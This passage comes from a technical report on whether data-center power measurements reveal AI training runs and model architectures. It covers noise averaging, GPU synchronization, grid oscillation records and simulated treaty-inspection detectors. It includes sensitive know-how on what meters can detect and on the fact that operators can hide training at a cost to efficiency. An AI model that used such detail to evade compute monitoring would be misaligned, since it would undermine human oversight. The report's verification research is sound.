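Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the traces expected under the two scenarios. The double bars mean squaring the difference at each reading, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose a site's power would differ by 1 kW between two candidate architectures at each of ten readings per iteration, and the noise in each reading is 10 kW. After one iteration, d is about 0.32 and the best chance of choosing correctly is 56%. Over 1,000 iterations, d grows by a factor of √1,000 to 10, and the chance rises above 99.9999%. If the two architectures produce identical totals, d is zero and the chance stays at 50% no matter how long the observer records.

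An observer can therefore overcome noise by taking more measurements, but no number of measurements will distinguish workloads that produce identical totals. The two alternating accelerators above, for example, would give the same reading as two accelerators that each draw a steady 600 W. Pipeline parallelism could produce similar overlaps in a real cluster, because its devices work on different layers at the same time.

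Hardware limits add to the ambiguity. Wang and colleagues found that larger models, batches and text sequences raise a GPU's power draw only until it nears its maximum, after which extra work takes longer instead of drawing more power. Two large layers in a row could therefore look like one long layer. On a single GPU, Maia and colleagues could find the boundary between layers from the brief dip in current between operations. But these dips would be among the first features to disappear from the combined signal when a cluster's GPUs are slightly out of step.

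### Other jobs behind the same meter

How well other jobs hide one job's power swings depends on how a facility divides its accelerators among jobs. The table compares three facilities with 10,000 accelerators each. It assumes that every accelerator's power swings by 100 W, that accelerators in the same job swing together, and that separate jobs have unrelated timing. The first row follows Ko and Zhu's assumption that one training run in a large AI data center takes 90% of the AI load and four smaller jobs share the other 10%.

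| Facility | Swing of the job of interest | Typical combined swing of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| One run on 9,000 accelerators, four jobs on 250 each | 900 kW | 50 kW |
| 100 training jobs on 100 accelerators each | 10 kW | about 100 kW |
| 1,250 copies of a model, each on 8 accelerators | 0.8 kW | about 28 kW |

In the first facility, the large run's power draw swings 18 times as much as everything else combined, so the other jobs hide very little of its iteration cycle. Ko and Zhu simulated a less dominant large run by reducing its share from 90% to 60% and giving the rest to a growing number of small jobs. The peak near 1 Hz shrank, but components near 0.5 Hz and 1.8 Hz grew, so the power spectrum did not become flat.

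In the second facility, the signal from the job of interest is a tenth as strong as its surroundings, and the jobs would be hard to separate by their iteration cadences. If 100 cadences lie between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, they are 0.01 Hz apart on average. A recording of several minutes could separate most of them if they were perfectly regular, but Ko and Zhu assume that iterations vary in length by about 10%. By a rough calculation, that would spread each job's peak over about 0.06 Hz, so the case for erasure is strong in a facility like this because each peak would overlap with several of its neighbors.

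#### Many copies of one model

In the third facility, each copy of the model answers requests from its own users. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, simulated a site with 240 servers answering requests, using power measurements from real GPUs and a day of request data from Microsoft. They shifted each server's requests in time by a random amount. The coefficient of variation of power draw (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the site.

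If the servers had been completely independent, the variation would have fallen to 0.583/√240, or about 0.04. Most of the remaining variation is probably the daily rise and fall in demand, which all the servers share and which dominates the simulated site's profile. This daily cycle reflects when people use the service and gives little information about the model. Wilkins and colleagues note that requests arriving at many servers together, as happens in practice, would weaken the smoothing.

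This argument has a gap, because the sum of identical copies running with unrelated timing loses the shape of the original waveform but keeps its spectrum. The cross terms between copies average to zero at every frequency, so the power spectrum of 1,250 copies is 1,250 times that of one copy. A rhythm shared by all copies, such as the rate at which the model produces words, could still appear as a peak in a long recording. The simulation's 250-millisecond steps are too coarse to test this for rapid word generation.

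Users also influence these rhythms. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle that appears when a server handles a fixed number of requests at a time. The requests start together, finish at similar times, and are replaced together. The cycle's length depends mainly on how long the answers are and how quickly the model writes them, so an observer would have to separate the effect of users' behavior from that of the model's speed.

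#### A shared rack

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tested whether programs can be recognized through a shared meter. They put one sensor, taking 120 readings a second, on the power supply of a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where 36 computers with ordinary processors ran scientific programs. They recorded 50 runs of each program and trained a classifier on features of the current, including wavelet coefficients, which measure how strongly the current fluctuates over different lengths of time.

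With one program running at a time, the classifier did well on six of the ten programs that Copos and Peisert evaluated, and it identified three of those without error. It did poorly on programs with a nearly constant power draw. Copos and Peisert then added recordings of other programs to simulate a busy rack. Average accuracy fell as they added more, but some demanding programs remained recognizable. For MiniFE, one of these, the classifier's precision and recall were still about 93% with ten other programs added.

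This is good evidence that sharing a meter doesn't hide everything. However, the test was somewhat easy, because each added recording began at a random point and could leave part of the target's trace untouched. The classifier also only had to recognize programs from a short list, and Copos and Peisert had limited success filtering out the other jobs.

#### Thousands of jobs in a simulated facility

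For AI training, the best available picture of a mixed facility is a simulation based on measurements of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded power ten times a second while they fine-tuned a language model and trained an image generator on up to 16 servers (nodes) with four GPUs each. They used these recordings to simulate a year at a 10 MW site with about 2,840 nodes, taking the pattern of job submissions mainly from an AI laboratory in Shanghai.

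The simulation results can be used to check how much of the jobs' own power fluctuation remains in the site's total. An idle node draws 420 W, and the site's average power at all four levels of use is consistent with a busy node drawing about 2.07 kW more. Multiplying 2.07 kW by the standard deviation of the number of busy nodes gives the standard deviation that the site's total power would have if every busy node drew constant power.

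| Average share of nodes in use | Jobs per day | Standard deviation of site power | Standard deviation from the number of busy nodes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,530 | 0.85 MW | 0.85 MW |
| 40% | 5,060 | 1.59 MW | 1.60 MW |
| 60% | 7,590 | 1.91 MW | 1.91 MW |
| 80% | 10,120 | 1.78 MW | 1.78 MW |

The last two columns are almost identical. Nearly all the variation in the site's power comes from jobs starting and stopping, not from what happens inside them. An observer with this profile could estimate how busy the site was but would learn very little about any model running there.

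However, the simulation advances one minute at a time, and a minute contains about 60 one-second iterations, so it could not have shown the iteration cycle even if the cycle had remained after summing. The study supports erasure for a meter that reports once a minute at a site with thousands of small jobs. It doesn't show what a faster meter would record there, and none of the simulated jobs resembles a training run that fills a whole site.

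### Whether a slow meter carries too little information

Another possible defense is that a slow meter simply can't transmit enough information to describe an architecture. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate for a channel with bandwidth B and signal-to-noise ratio SNR:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this formula to treaty verification, where the concern is a host who deliberately smuggles data past inspectors. It proposes tolerating leaks of a few thousand bits per second, because sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years.

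Describing an architecture takes far fewer bits than describing a set of weights. Listing 50 operations of 12 possible types takes up to 180 bits, as calculated earlier. Giving each operation five dimensions of 10 bits adds 2,500, for a total of about 2,700 bits. Transmitting that at 5,000 bits per second takes about half a second, so a rate limit that protects the weights does not protect the architecture.

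Limited capacity alone does not protect the architecture. A meter that takes ten readings a second has a bandwidth of 5 Hz. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, its capacity is 5 × log₂(1,001), or about 50 bits per second, which is 4.3 million bits a day. At that rate, the 2,700-bit description would take less than a minute to transmit. Even if the noise were 100 times as strong as the signal, the channel could carry about 6,200 bits a day.

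But the formula gives the most information that a signal designed for communication could carry. A training run's signal isn't designed for that, and it is nearly the same in every iteration. Suppose the iterations are identical and last exactly one second. Apart from its constant average, the trace then has components below 5 Hz only at 1, 2, 3 and 4 Hz. Each component has a strength and a timing, which makes eight numbers. If the noise allows about 5 bits of precision for each number, the first iteration provides about 40 bits.

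Each later iteration repeats the same eight numbers. Averaging all 86,400 iterations in a day reduces the noise by a factor of about 294, which adds roughly 8 bits of precision to each number. The day's total is about 105 bits, compared with a theoretical capacity of 4.3 million bits.

A compact description of a standard transformer might fit into 105 bits, but these particular bits describe the power profile of an iteration, such as how long the arithmetic lasts and how far the power falls afterward. Many architectures could produce the same profile. The observer gets new information mainly when the job changes, for example when the operator uses a larger batch or restarts the run on a different number of accelerators, because each change provides another profile of the same model.

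### A cluster given over to one run

When one run takes up nearly the whole cluster, other jobs do little to mask its signal. The square-root law also stops applying to the iteration cycle, because the law is for unrelated devices and the run's GPUs are synchronized. Ko and Zhu themselves treat the GPUs in a large run as a scaled-up version of one GPU. In the H100 measurements, the standard deviation of a job's power grew in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 16. That figure doesn't isolate the iterations, since it covers the whole job, including start-up and evaluation pauses. But there is no sign in it that the nodes' fluctuations cancel out.

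The delays between devices remain a problem, but mainly for short patterns, so they could erase the layers while leaving the iteration cycle intact.

How much a single cluster-wide total reveals about the architecture depends on how the run divides its work. With pure data parallelism and accelerators that stay in step, the total is as informative as the trace of one device. With an eight-stage pipeline, the total mixes signals from up to eight layers at once, and a longer recording would reduce the noise but not separate the layers.

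## The case that synchronized training preserves the architecture signal

Power swings cancel only if accelerators drift out of step, and in synchronized training they can't drift far. Each iteration ends with an exchange of gradients, and no accelerator can begin the next until it has the result. Fast accelerators therefore wait for slow ones, and they all start again together.

Suppose each accelerator's iterations vary in length by about 1 millisecond, independently of the others. If the accelerators didn't wait for each other, these differences would accumulate, and after 10,000 iterations the timing spread would be about 1 ms × √10,000, or 100 milliseconds. Waiting at each exchange removes the accumulated differences, so the accelerators start iteration 10,000 about as close together as they started iteration 2.

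The accelerators also run the same program. The power pattern they have in common therefore adds coherently, while fluctuations peculiar to each chip add incoherently. If the common pattern has amplitude A on each device and the independent fluctuations have standard deviation σ, the ratio of pattern to fluctuation in the total is

NA / (√N σ) = √N × A/σ

Suppose the common pattern on one chip is 1.5 W and the chip's own fluctuations are 15 W, a ratio of 0.1. Across 10,000 chips in step, the pattern is 15 kW and the fluctuations are 1.5 kW, a ratio of 10. An observer with a probe on one chip would have to align and average 10,000 iterations to get the same improvement. A large cluster might therefore show some features more clearly than a single chip. The formula leaves out cooling and other non-accelerator equipment, and disturbances that affect all the accelerators at once.

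Waiting for other accelerators also makes each device's power vary more over an iteration. In the single A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the variation was only about 0.4% of the device's power, whereas power drops by about 30% during synchronization in a large run. For an accelerator that draws 700 W, those percentages correspond to about 3 W and 210 W. Across 10,000 accelerators in step, the total swings would be 28 kW and 2.1 MW.

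A third advantage for the observer is that the drop in power marks the boundary between iterations. Most of the single-device experiments relied on knowing when a run began. With a cluster, an observer could cut the trace at each drop, line up the pieces and average them without a timing signal from the host. But the meter would have to be fast enough to locate each drop precisely. At ten readings a second, the error could be tens of milliseconds, longer than the forward pass of one micro-batch in the 80-layer example.

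The strongest form of the argument extends to individual layers. If the accelerators in a purely data-parallel run stayed synchronized to within a small fraction of a layer's duration, each layer's power pattern would grow in proportion to N, just as the iteration cycle does. This claim rests on the arithmetic, since most of the evidence from working data centers concerns much slower patterns.

### Power swings in working data centers

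Power engineers already treat AI training as an unusual load. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the power draws of many unrelated tasks average out in an ordinary data center, while training makes the draw of many servers rise and fall together. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, issued an alert about large loads. The alert lists AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations on the grid, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

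Meta's 2024 paper on the language model Llama 3 gave an early account of these swings, describing changes of tens of megawatts across a data center as its GPUs raised or lowered their power together. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's paper for two causes: all the GPUs may be waiting for a collective communication to finish, or for a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model. Meta's figure shows that thousands of GPUs can change power together, but it doesn't give the size of the regular iteration cycle, because training programs save checkpoints far less often than they exchange gradients.

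A trace from a large training job shows that cycle more clearly. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) includes power readings from racks of DGX-H100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The power alternates abruptly between a high level during computation and a low level during communication. According to the paper, such swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts at scale.

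The swings can be deeper than the 30% that Ko and Zhu assume. Krajacic and colleagues include a load profile that moves between 50% and 100% of the rated load once a second, and cite Choukse and colleagues for swings between 10% and 100%. Krajacic and colleagues put the frequency of the swings at 0.05–1 Hz, while *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts it at 0.2–3 Hz and treats the total load as a square wave that repeats with each iteration.

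These papers contain fewer independent measurements than their number suggests. In *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers*, Yan, Joswig-Jones and colleagues (2026) write that the load keeps its two-phase pattern "rather than averaging out", but they cite Choukse and colleagues for this. They also reuse the trace from the DGX-H100 racks and present it as the power consumption of a data center. Krajacic and colleagues, like Chatterjee and colleagues, rely on the Choukse paper for their descriptions of synchronized swings.

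Dominion's oscillation of about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle about every 2.5 seconds, is separate evidence, measured at the point farthest from the chips. The oscillation had passed through all the equipment between the computers and the grid and was still strong enough to show in the utility's phasor measurements.

Dominion's record is strong evidence that a slow computing rhythm can reach the grid, but weaker evidence that AI training produced it. Cheerla discusses the record alongside synchronized training but attributes the oscillation to "workload duty cycling", a broader term. The frequency is also ambiguous. It is below the 0.5–1.5 Hz that Ko and Zhu assume for training but within the 0.3–0.7 Hz they assume for fine-tuning. It is also within the range of the A100's power-management line, although that line should add up only incoherently across GPUs.

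### Faster fluctuations inside the compute phase

An observer interested in architecture would want a signal faster than the iteration cycle. Krajacic and colleagues write that a training load can also fluctuate at 5–30 Hz during the high-power phase of each slower cycle. In the 80-layer example, a micro-batch takes about 88 milliseconds, which corresponds to 11 Hz, so micro-batches could cause these fluctuations. If they do, a measurement of the total load might reveal the schedule within an iteration, the third of the five levels of detail.

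The claim comes from a 2026 conference paper by Biswas, Varghese and colleagues, *Evaluating the Risk to Bulk Power System Reliability from Large Load Induced Oscillations*. When they describe the load, Krajacic and colleagues don't explain the fast fluctuations or say where anyone measured them. Because they are studying slower grid oscillations, they filter out of their own load profiles the fast variations that an observer would most want to examine.

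Some of the researchers behind the conference paper have since described the same phenomenon elsewhere. The report by Chatterjee and colleagues, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, puts the faster oscillations at 5–59 Hz and attributes them to synchronized workload cycles in general. Chatterjee, Biswas and Kincic (2026), in *Effects of AI Training Power Fluctuations on Hydro-Generator Systems*, use the same range and mention neither layers nor micro-batches. The range reveals little about training, because 5–59 Hz is the usual definition of the "sub-synchronous" band on a 60 Hz grid. The connection to micro-batches therefore remains a plausible guess in these later accounts.

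There are other ways to get power in this band. Any wave with sharp edges contains harmonics, which are components at whole-number multiples of its basic frequency. Krajacic and colleagues give the amplitude of harmonic h of a square wave as

A_h = (4P_f / hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

where P_f is half the difference between the high and low power levels, and D is the fraction of the cycle spent at high power. Take a one-second cycle with a 2 MW swing that spends 70% of its time at high power. The component at 1 Hz has an amplitude of about 1.03 MW, and the 11th harmonic, at 11 Hz, has an amplitude of about 94 kW. This cluster would produce some power at the micro-batch rate even if it had no micro-batches.

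The timing of the fluctuations and the sharpness of their spectral peak would help distinguish harmonics from a separate rhythm. A square wave is flat during its high-power phase, so its harmonics can't explain fluctuations within that phase, which is where Krajacic and colleagues place them. Harmonics also blur quickly when iterations vary in length. With the 10% variation that Ko and Zhu assume, a one-second iteration typically ends about 0.1 seconds early or late, which is more than a full cycle at 11 Hz. The harmonics near 11 Hz would then merge into a smooth background, so a distinct peak there would suggest another source. That source might not be the training program, since power equipment can oscillate in the same band. Another Dominion record shows a 14.7 Hz oscillation caused by faulty UPS behavior.

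Layers are a less likely source than micro-batches. In the 80-layer example, they pass at 1.4–2.7 kHz, at least 45 times too fast for the band. But a very slow run could bring them into range. At 0.05 Hz, the lowest frequency that Krajacic and colleagues give, an iteration lasts 20 seconds. If 14 of those seconds were arithmetic and the run didn't divide its data into micro-batches, the forward pass would take about 4.7 seconds. Each of the 80 layers would then take 58 milliseconds, or 17 Hz. Dividing the data into eight micro-batches would raise the rate to about 137 Hz, well outside the band. A slow run without micro-batches is probably unusual, since large runs often can't fit an iteration's data in memory at once.

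According to Cheerla, the American utility Southern Company now limits both kinds of oscillation at the grid connection. For a large load, the cap is 10 MW for slow oscillations (0.1 to 5 Hz) and drops to 2.5 MW for faster ones, up to 55 Hz. Compliance monitoring could eventually produce better records of the faster band. Ordinary phasor measurement units record it poorly because their filters weaken fast oscillations, as Chatterjee and colleagues show. A load may therefore have a fast oscillation that the grid record doesn't show.

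### Finding training in simulated facility power

Kimpson and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of what a slow meter could detect. They asked whether an inspector could tell if a site declared to be answering users' requests was secretly training a model instead. All of their facility traces were simulated.

They built the training load from Ko and Zhu's two-level model and added a slow drift in the cadence. Iteration i lasts

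T_i = 1 / (f₀ × g_i × (1 + ξ_i))

Here f₀ is the run's base iteration rate, which the simulation picks at random between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The term ξ_i is a new random number for each iteration, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The drift g_i changes gradually, tends to return to 1, and represents slowdowns that can last from tens of seconds to hours in a real run. If f₀ is 1 Hz, g_i is 0.9 and ξ_i is −0.05, the iteration lasts about 1.17 seconds.

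Each simulated site had one dominant workload with 90% of the peak AI power. Four smaller training runs shared another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs shared the last 5%. The dominant workload was training in half of the traces and inference (a model answering requests) in the other half, with the same kinds of background jobs in both. Kimpson and colleagues gave the inference load a steady base, irregular fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and short pulses for new prompts. They deliberately made the fluctuations large, so that inference put more power than training into the frequency band they searched, but without a narrow peak.

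#### Following a cadence that moves

Kimpson and colleagues analyzed each 300-second trace with a line tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a peak as it moves. A test for a peak at one fixed frequency works badly over that time if the cadence drifts, because the peak spreads out.

The tracker divides the trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. It examines 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart. For each one, it computes the contrast L, the natural logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median power in the band. It then looks for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

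V = (total L along the path − total number of frequency steps moved) / 36

Suppose the path is at 0.9375 Hz in one frame, with a contrast of 2.0. In the next frame, the contrast is only 0.4 at 0.9375 Hz but 2.2 at 1.0 Hz. Staying at 0.9375 Hz gives a total of 2.4. Moving up one step, which carries a penalty of 1, gives 2.0 + 2.2 − 1 = 3.2, so the path moves. A steady or slowly drifting cadence scores high because it stands out in frame after frame. Random peaks in an inference load jump around, and the step penalties for following them exceed the contrast gained.

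The tracker uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best of 23³⁶ possible paths without trying them all. In each frame, the algorithm keeps only the best path to each frequency. It can drop any worse path to the same point because whatever comes next would add the same amount to both.

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at a score of about 0.91 so that about 1% of the traces without a dominant training run would exceed it. An inference trace they show as an example scored 0.73.

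#### Detection rates

The tracker detected every training run when the standard deviation of the cadence drift was 0.4 Hz or less. It detected 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, a very large drift for a cadence that starts between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A benchmark given the exact average spectra of both kinds of site detected every run, so the tracker was at most four percentage points below the best possible result.

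Removing the background jobs changed the tracker's detection rate by at most two percentage points. This fits the earlier calculation for a facility dominated by one run.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per 300-second window, an inspector who acted on every alarm would wrongly accuse an honest site about three times a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms by combining evidence from successive windows, and only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run then produced an alarm. An operator trying to hide a run can lower the detection rate, but in their simulations the most effective methods made training much less efficient.

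#### The minimum meter

The meter can be quite slow, as long as it doesn't average away the cycle. Each row of the table changes one property of the simulated measurement and leaves the others at their standard settings (20 readings a second, no averaging and no filtering by the power path).

| Change to the measurement | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 or 10 readings a second | nearly all |
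| 1 reading a second | 33% |
| 0.5 readings a second | no better than chance |
| Each reading averages the last 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| Each reading averages the last second | 32% |
| Power path removes half the signal in a band around the cadence | nearly all |
| Power path removes 90–100% of the signal around 1.0–1.2 Hz | 45–63% |

Averaging readings over a window of length τ multiplies the amplitude of a cycle of frequency f by |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|. For a 1 Hz cycle, a half-second window leaves 64% of the amplitude. A one-second window removes it completely, because every reading covers one full cycle and comes out the same.

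Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a meter needs at least two readings a second and an averaging window of no more than half a second. The two-reading minimum relies on aliasing. A meter with a filter that prevents aliasing would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the searched band. The treaty meter they expect would meet either requirement.

These results are better evidence about detection than about synchronization. The simulation represents the dominant run as a single two-level wave, scaled to 90% of the load, so the coherent addition of power across thousands of accelerators is assumed rather than simulated. In the standard setup, the power path also passes the signal unchanged. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference load themselves and haven't compared it with real traces. They note that some inference, such as running a model over a large batch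 of stored data, may have a regular cycle much like training. A real site could therefore produce more false alarms than the simulated ones. The researchers plan to repeat the work with an external meter on real multi-GPU training.

### An iteration cycle is not a layer

One objection is that this evidence shows only that the iteration cadence survives, while an architecture consists of layers. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim to identify the model being trained, and their simulation couldn't have tested whether this is possible. It generates 20 power values a second and, like Ko and Zhu's model, replaces all detail within a phase with random noise. An 8-layer network and an 80-layer network with the same cadence and the same share of communication would have produced statistically identical traces. The tracker then discards most of the remaining information, since it uses only the strength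 of frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

Not all the advantages of a large cluster carry over to layers. The iteration cycle becomes deeper on each device because the device has to wait for others. The brief dips that Maia and colleagues used to separate layers come from pauses between operations inside one chip, so adding more chips doesn't deepen them on each chip. These dips can benefit only from coherent addition, which requires the accelerators to be synchronized much more closely than the iteration cycle does.

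The field records barely limit how far out of step the accelerators might be. If half of a cluster ran 50 milliseconds behind the other half, the 1 Hz component of the total power would shrink by only about 1%, and a rack or grid record would look much as it does now. A 10 Hz pattern would cancel completely, because 50 milliseconds is half of its cycle. In the 80-layer example, the forward pass of a micro-batch takes 29 milliseconds, so one half of the cluster could have finished all 80 layers before the other half began the first.

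## How closely accelerators keep in step during a layer

All the accelerators in a training run synchronize once per iteration, when they exchange gradients. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cluster as running in "near lockstep", which is accurate enough for the paper's purpose of protecting the grid from power swings. Detecting individual layers requires the accelerators to be much more closely synchronized, and how closely depends on how long a layer lasts. In the 80-layer example, which used invented figures, a layer's forward pass took under 0.4 milliseconds.

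### The timescales of a real run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives enough detail about Meta's largest Llama 3 model to work out real figures. The model has 405 billion weights (also called parameters) in 126 layers. In its main configuration, Meta trained 128 copies of the model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Each copy occupied 16 pipeline groups, and the eight GPUs in each group split every layer by tensor parallelism. Each training iteration processed about 16.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per copy. Each GPU averaged 400 trillion useful operations a second.

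Training takes about six operations per weight per token. The forward pass needs two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass needs four. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for estimating the performance of AI systems, uses the same rule. It gives

iteration time = 6 × parameters × tokens / total useful arithmetic rate

For Llama 3, that is 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million, divided by 16,384 × 400 trillion, or about 6.2 seconds.

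The same reasoning gives the time for one layer. A layer has about 3.2 billion weights, and its forward pass takes two operations per weight for each of the 8,192 tokens in a sequence. Eight GPUs, each running 400 trillion operations a second, need about 16 milliseconds for the forward pass and about 33 for the backward pass. The true times are probably a little shorter, because the average of 400 trillion includes periods when the GPUs were waiting.

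These layers are about 40 times slower than those in the invented example, mainly because each layer is so large. Their forward passes follow one another at about 60 Hz and their backward passes at about 30 Hz, which is in or very near the 5–59 Hz band of the fluctuations that Chatterjee and colleagues describe. In the invented example, only micro-batches were slow enough to cause such fluctuations. The layers of a run like Llama 3's could also cause them, but nobody has shown that they do.

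Cluster size has little effect on a layer's duration. Meta also ran the model on 8,192 GPUs with the same number of tokens per iteration. The formula gives 11.6 seconds for an iteration on that cluster, nearly twice as long, but 15 milliseconds for a layer.

An observer who wants to work out a layer's dimensions has to time its parts. Each Llama 3 layer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The published widths imply that attention contains about 18% of a layer's weights. It would therefore take roughly 3 of the layer's 16 milliseconds, and timing it would require measuring signal changes at a few hundred hertz. The dips between individual operations, which Maia and colleagues used on one GPU, are even shorter.

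Iterations are also slower than the simulations assume. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports a median iteration time of 19.3 seconds for a production run on more than 64,000 GPUs. That is an iteration rate of about 0.05 Hz, compared with 0.16 Hz for Llama 3. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searched no lower than 0.3 Hz and used 16-second frames, which are too short to hold one iteration of the larger run. Harmonics of a slow iteration rate could still fall in the searched range, but an inspector would do better to use longer frames and search lower frequencies.

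### What a timing spread removes

Suppose the devices run the same pattern with a timing spread of s, and their delays follow a normal distribution. A component of the pattern at frequency f then keeps only a fraction r of its full coherent strength:

r = exp(−2π²f²s²)

The formula comes from averaging cos(2πf(t − τ)) over the delays τ.

| Frequency | What repeats at about this rate | s = 0.1 ms | s = 1 ms | s = 10 ms |
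|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | a fast iteration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 Hz | forward passes of Llama 3 layers | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.0008 |
| 100 Hz | features of about 10 ms | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 300 Hz | features of about 3 ms, such as attention | 0.98 | 0.17 | practically 0 |
| 1 kHz | features of about 1 ms | 0.82 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | practically 0 |

Because s and f are squared in the exponent, the loss sets in abruptly as either increases. A spread of 1 millisecond leaves most of a 100 Hz component intact but removes essentially all of a 1 kHz component.

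A real total doesn't fall to three billionths, however, because a finite number of devices never cancel perfectly. Including the incoherent part, the typical fraction that remains is

√(r² + (1 − r²)/N)

With 10,000 devices and r close to zero, this is √(1/10,000), or 1%.

How an observer could use that 1% depends on whether the delays change between iterations. If each device's delay stays the same, the total repeats exactly and produces sharp spectral lines, which a longer recording separates from the noise. The lines are at the right frequencies but have the wrong heights, because the delays multiply each one by a random factor. Suppose one device's pattern is three times as strong at 300 Hz as at 400 Hz. If the factors happen to be 0.5% and 1.5%, the two lines come out equally tall. The observer could learn how often something repeats but could not reconstruct the waveform.

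If the delays change from one iteration to the next, averaging the waveform removes what is left of the signal. Averaging the strength of each frequency instead would gradually recover the correct relative strengths, as with the independent copies of a model that answer users' requests. The observer would still not know the relative timing of those frequencies, and would have to find a signal of 1% among everything else the meter records.

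### Within a tensor-parallel group

The GPUs in a tensor group are the closest to lockstep, because none of them can finish a layer without the others' results. To measure how close they are, Devraj, Bowen and Singh recorded about 293,000 collectives (exchanges that need data from every GPU in a group) while fine-tuning four language models on servers with four or eight GPUs (*The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, 2026).

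The GPUs' clocks didn't agree closely enough to compare arrival times directly, so Devraj and colleagues used the fact that all the GPUs finish a collective at nearly the same moment. A GPU that arrives early spends longer in the collective, so its waiting time is the time it spends there minus the shortest time any GPU in the group spends there. If the last GPU to arrive spends 0.5 milliseconds in a collective, a GPU that spends 1.4 milliseconds there arrived 0.9 milliseconds earlier.

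Devraj and colleagues found that GPUs of the same model, doing the same amount of work, reached the same collective operation hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. GPUs in an eight-GPU group could spend nearly 40% of their tensor-parallel communication time waiting. The researchers traced 78% of the delay to matrix multiplications that took longer on some GPUs than on others. Locking the clock speed reduced the differences but did not eliminate them, and it slowed training by up to 14%, so operators have little reason to do it.

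For eight normally distributed arrival times, a gap of 1 millisecond between the first and last corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35 milliseconds. The group's total would then keep 99% of a 60 Hz component, 80% at 300 Hz and 9% at 1 kHz. With a gap of 3 milliseconds, the figure at 300 Hz drops to about 14%. These values apply just before a collective, when the GPUs are least aligned, and they are almost perfectly aligned again just after it.

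Measurements of a tensor group would therefore show its layers clearly, and often the main parts of each layer. In Meta's cluster, a rack held two servers with eight GPUs each, so a rack meter would combine two tensor groups, while a meter at the switchboard would combine 2,048. Timing differences between groups are a much smaller obstacle at the rack than at the facility, provided the rack meter is fast enough.

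Tensor groups also leave more of the signal in a facility's total. If GPUs stay in step in groups of eight, the independent units in the formula for the remainder are groups, not GPUs. For 10,000 GPUs, the remainder is then 1/√1,250, or 2.8%, instead of 1%. Nvidia now links 72 GPUs in a rack closely enough for them to communicate within every layer, and plans systems with 1,152. If all the GPUs in each system stayed in step, the remainder for 10,000 GPUs would be 8.5% with 72 per system and about a third with 1,152.

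Larger groups of GPUs are harder to keep in step because the delay depends on the slowest GPU, and a larger group is more likely to contain a very slow one. Devraj and colleagues calculate that the average delay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the group's size. Their model, fitted to a run on four GPUs, predicted the variation in computing time on 128 GPUs well.

### Copies between exchanges

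Different copies of the model don't exchange results inside each layer. *Malleus* (2024), a system for training on GPUs of unequal speed, relies on the fact that only GPUs in the same tensor group have to synchronize at every layer when a run combines several kinds of parallelism. Meta's copies synchronized after each training step, so they could drift out of step for about six seconds.

GPUs doing the same work can take different amounts of time. Golden and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplications on thousands of GPUs in Meta's production clusters and found that running times varied by 1.6–14% between GPUs, depending on the test. On a single typical GPU, running times varied by 1.0–6.5% over 1,000 repetitions. Overheating was a common cause. In one set of measurements, thermal limits caused 76% of changes in clock frequency.

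A copy of Llama 3 runs at roughly the pace of the slowest of its 128 GPUs, so copies vary less in speed than individual GPUs do. If GPU speeds are normally distributed, the spread among copies is a little under half the spread among GPUs. If GPUs differ by 1%, copies would differ by about 0.4% and finish an iteration about 25 milliseconds apart, which is longer than a layer's forward pass. Even if copies differed by only 0.1%, they would finish 6 milliseconds apart, which would leave less than a tenth of the 60 Hz component.

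Random variation adds up more slowly than a lasting difference in speed, because independent errors partly cancel. A Llama 3 GPU performs about 126 forward and 126 backward layer passes in an iteration. If the duration of each pass varied independently by 2%, the total drift would be about 8 milliseconds, which is still enough to reduce the 60 Hz component to the level of the incoherent remainder.

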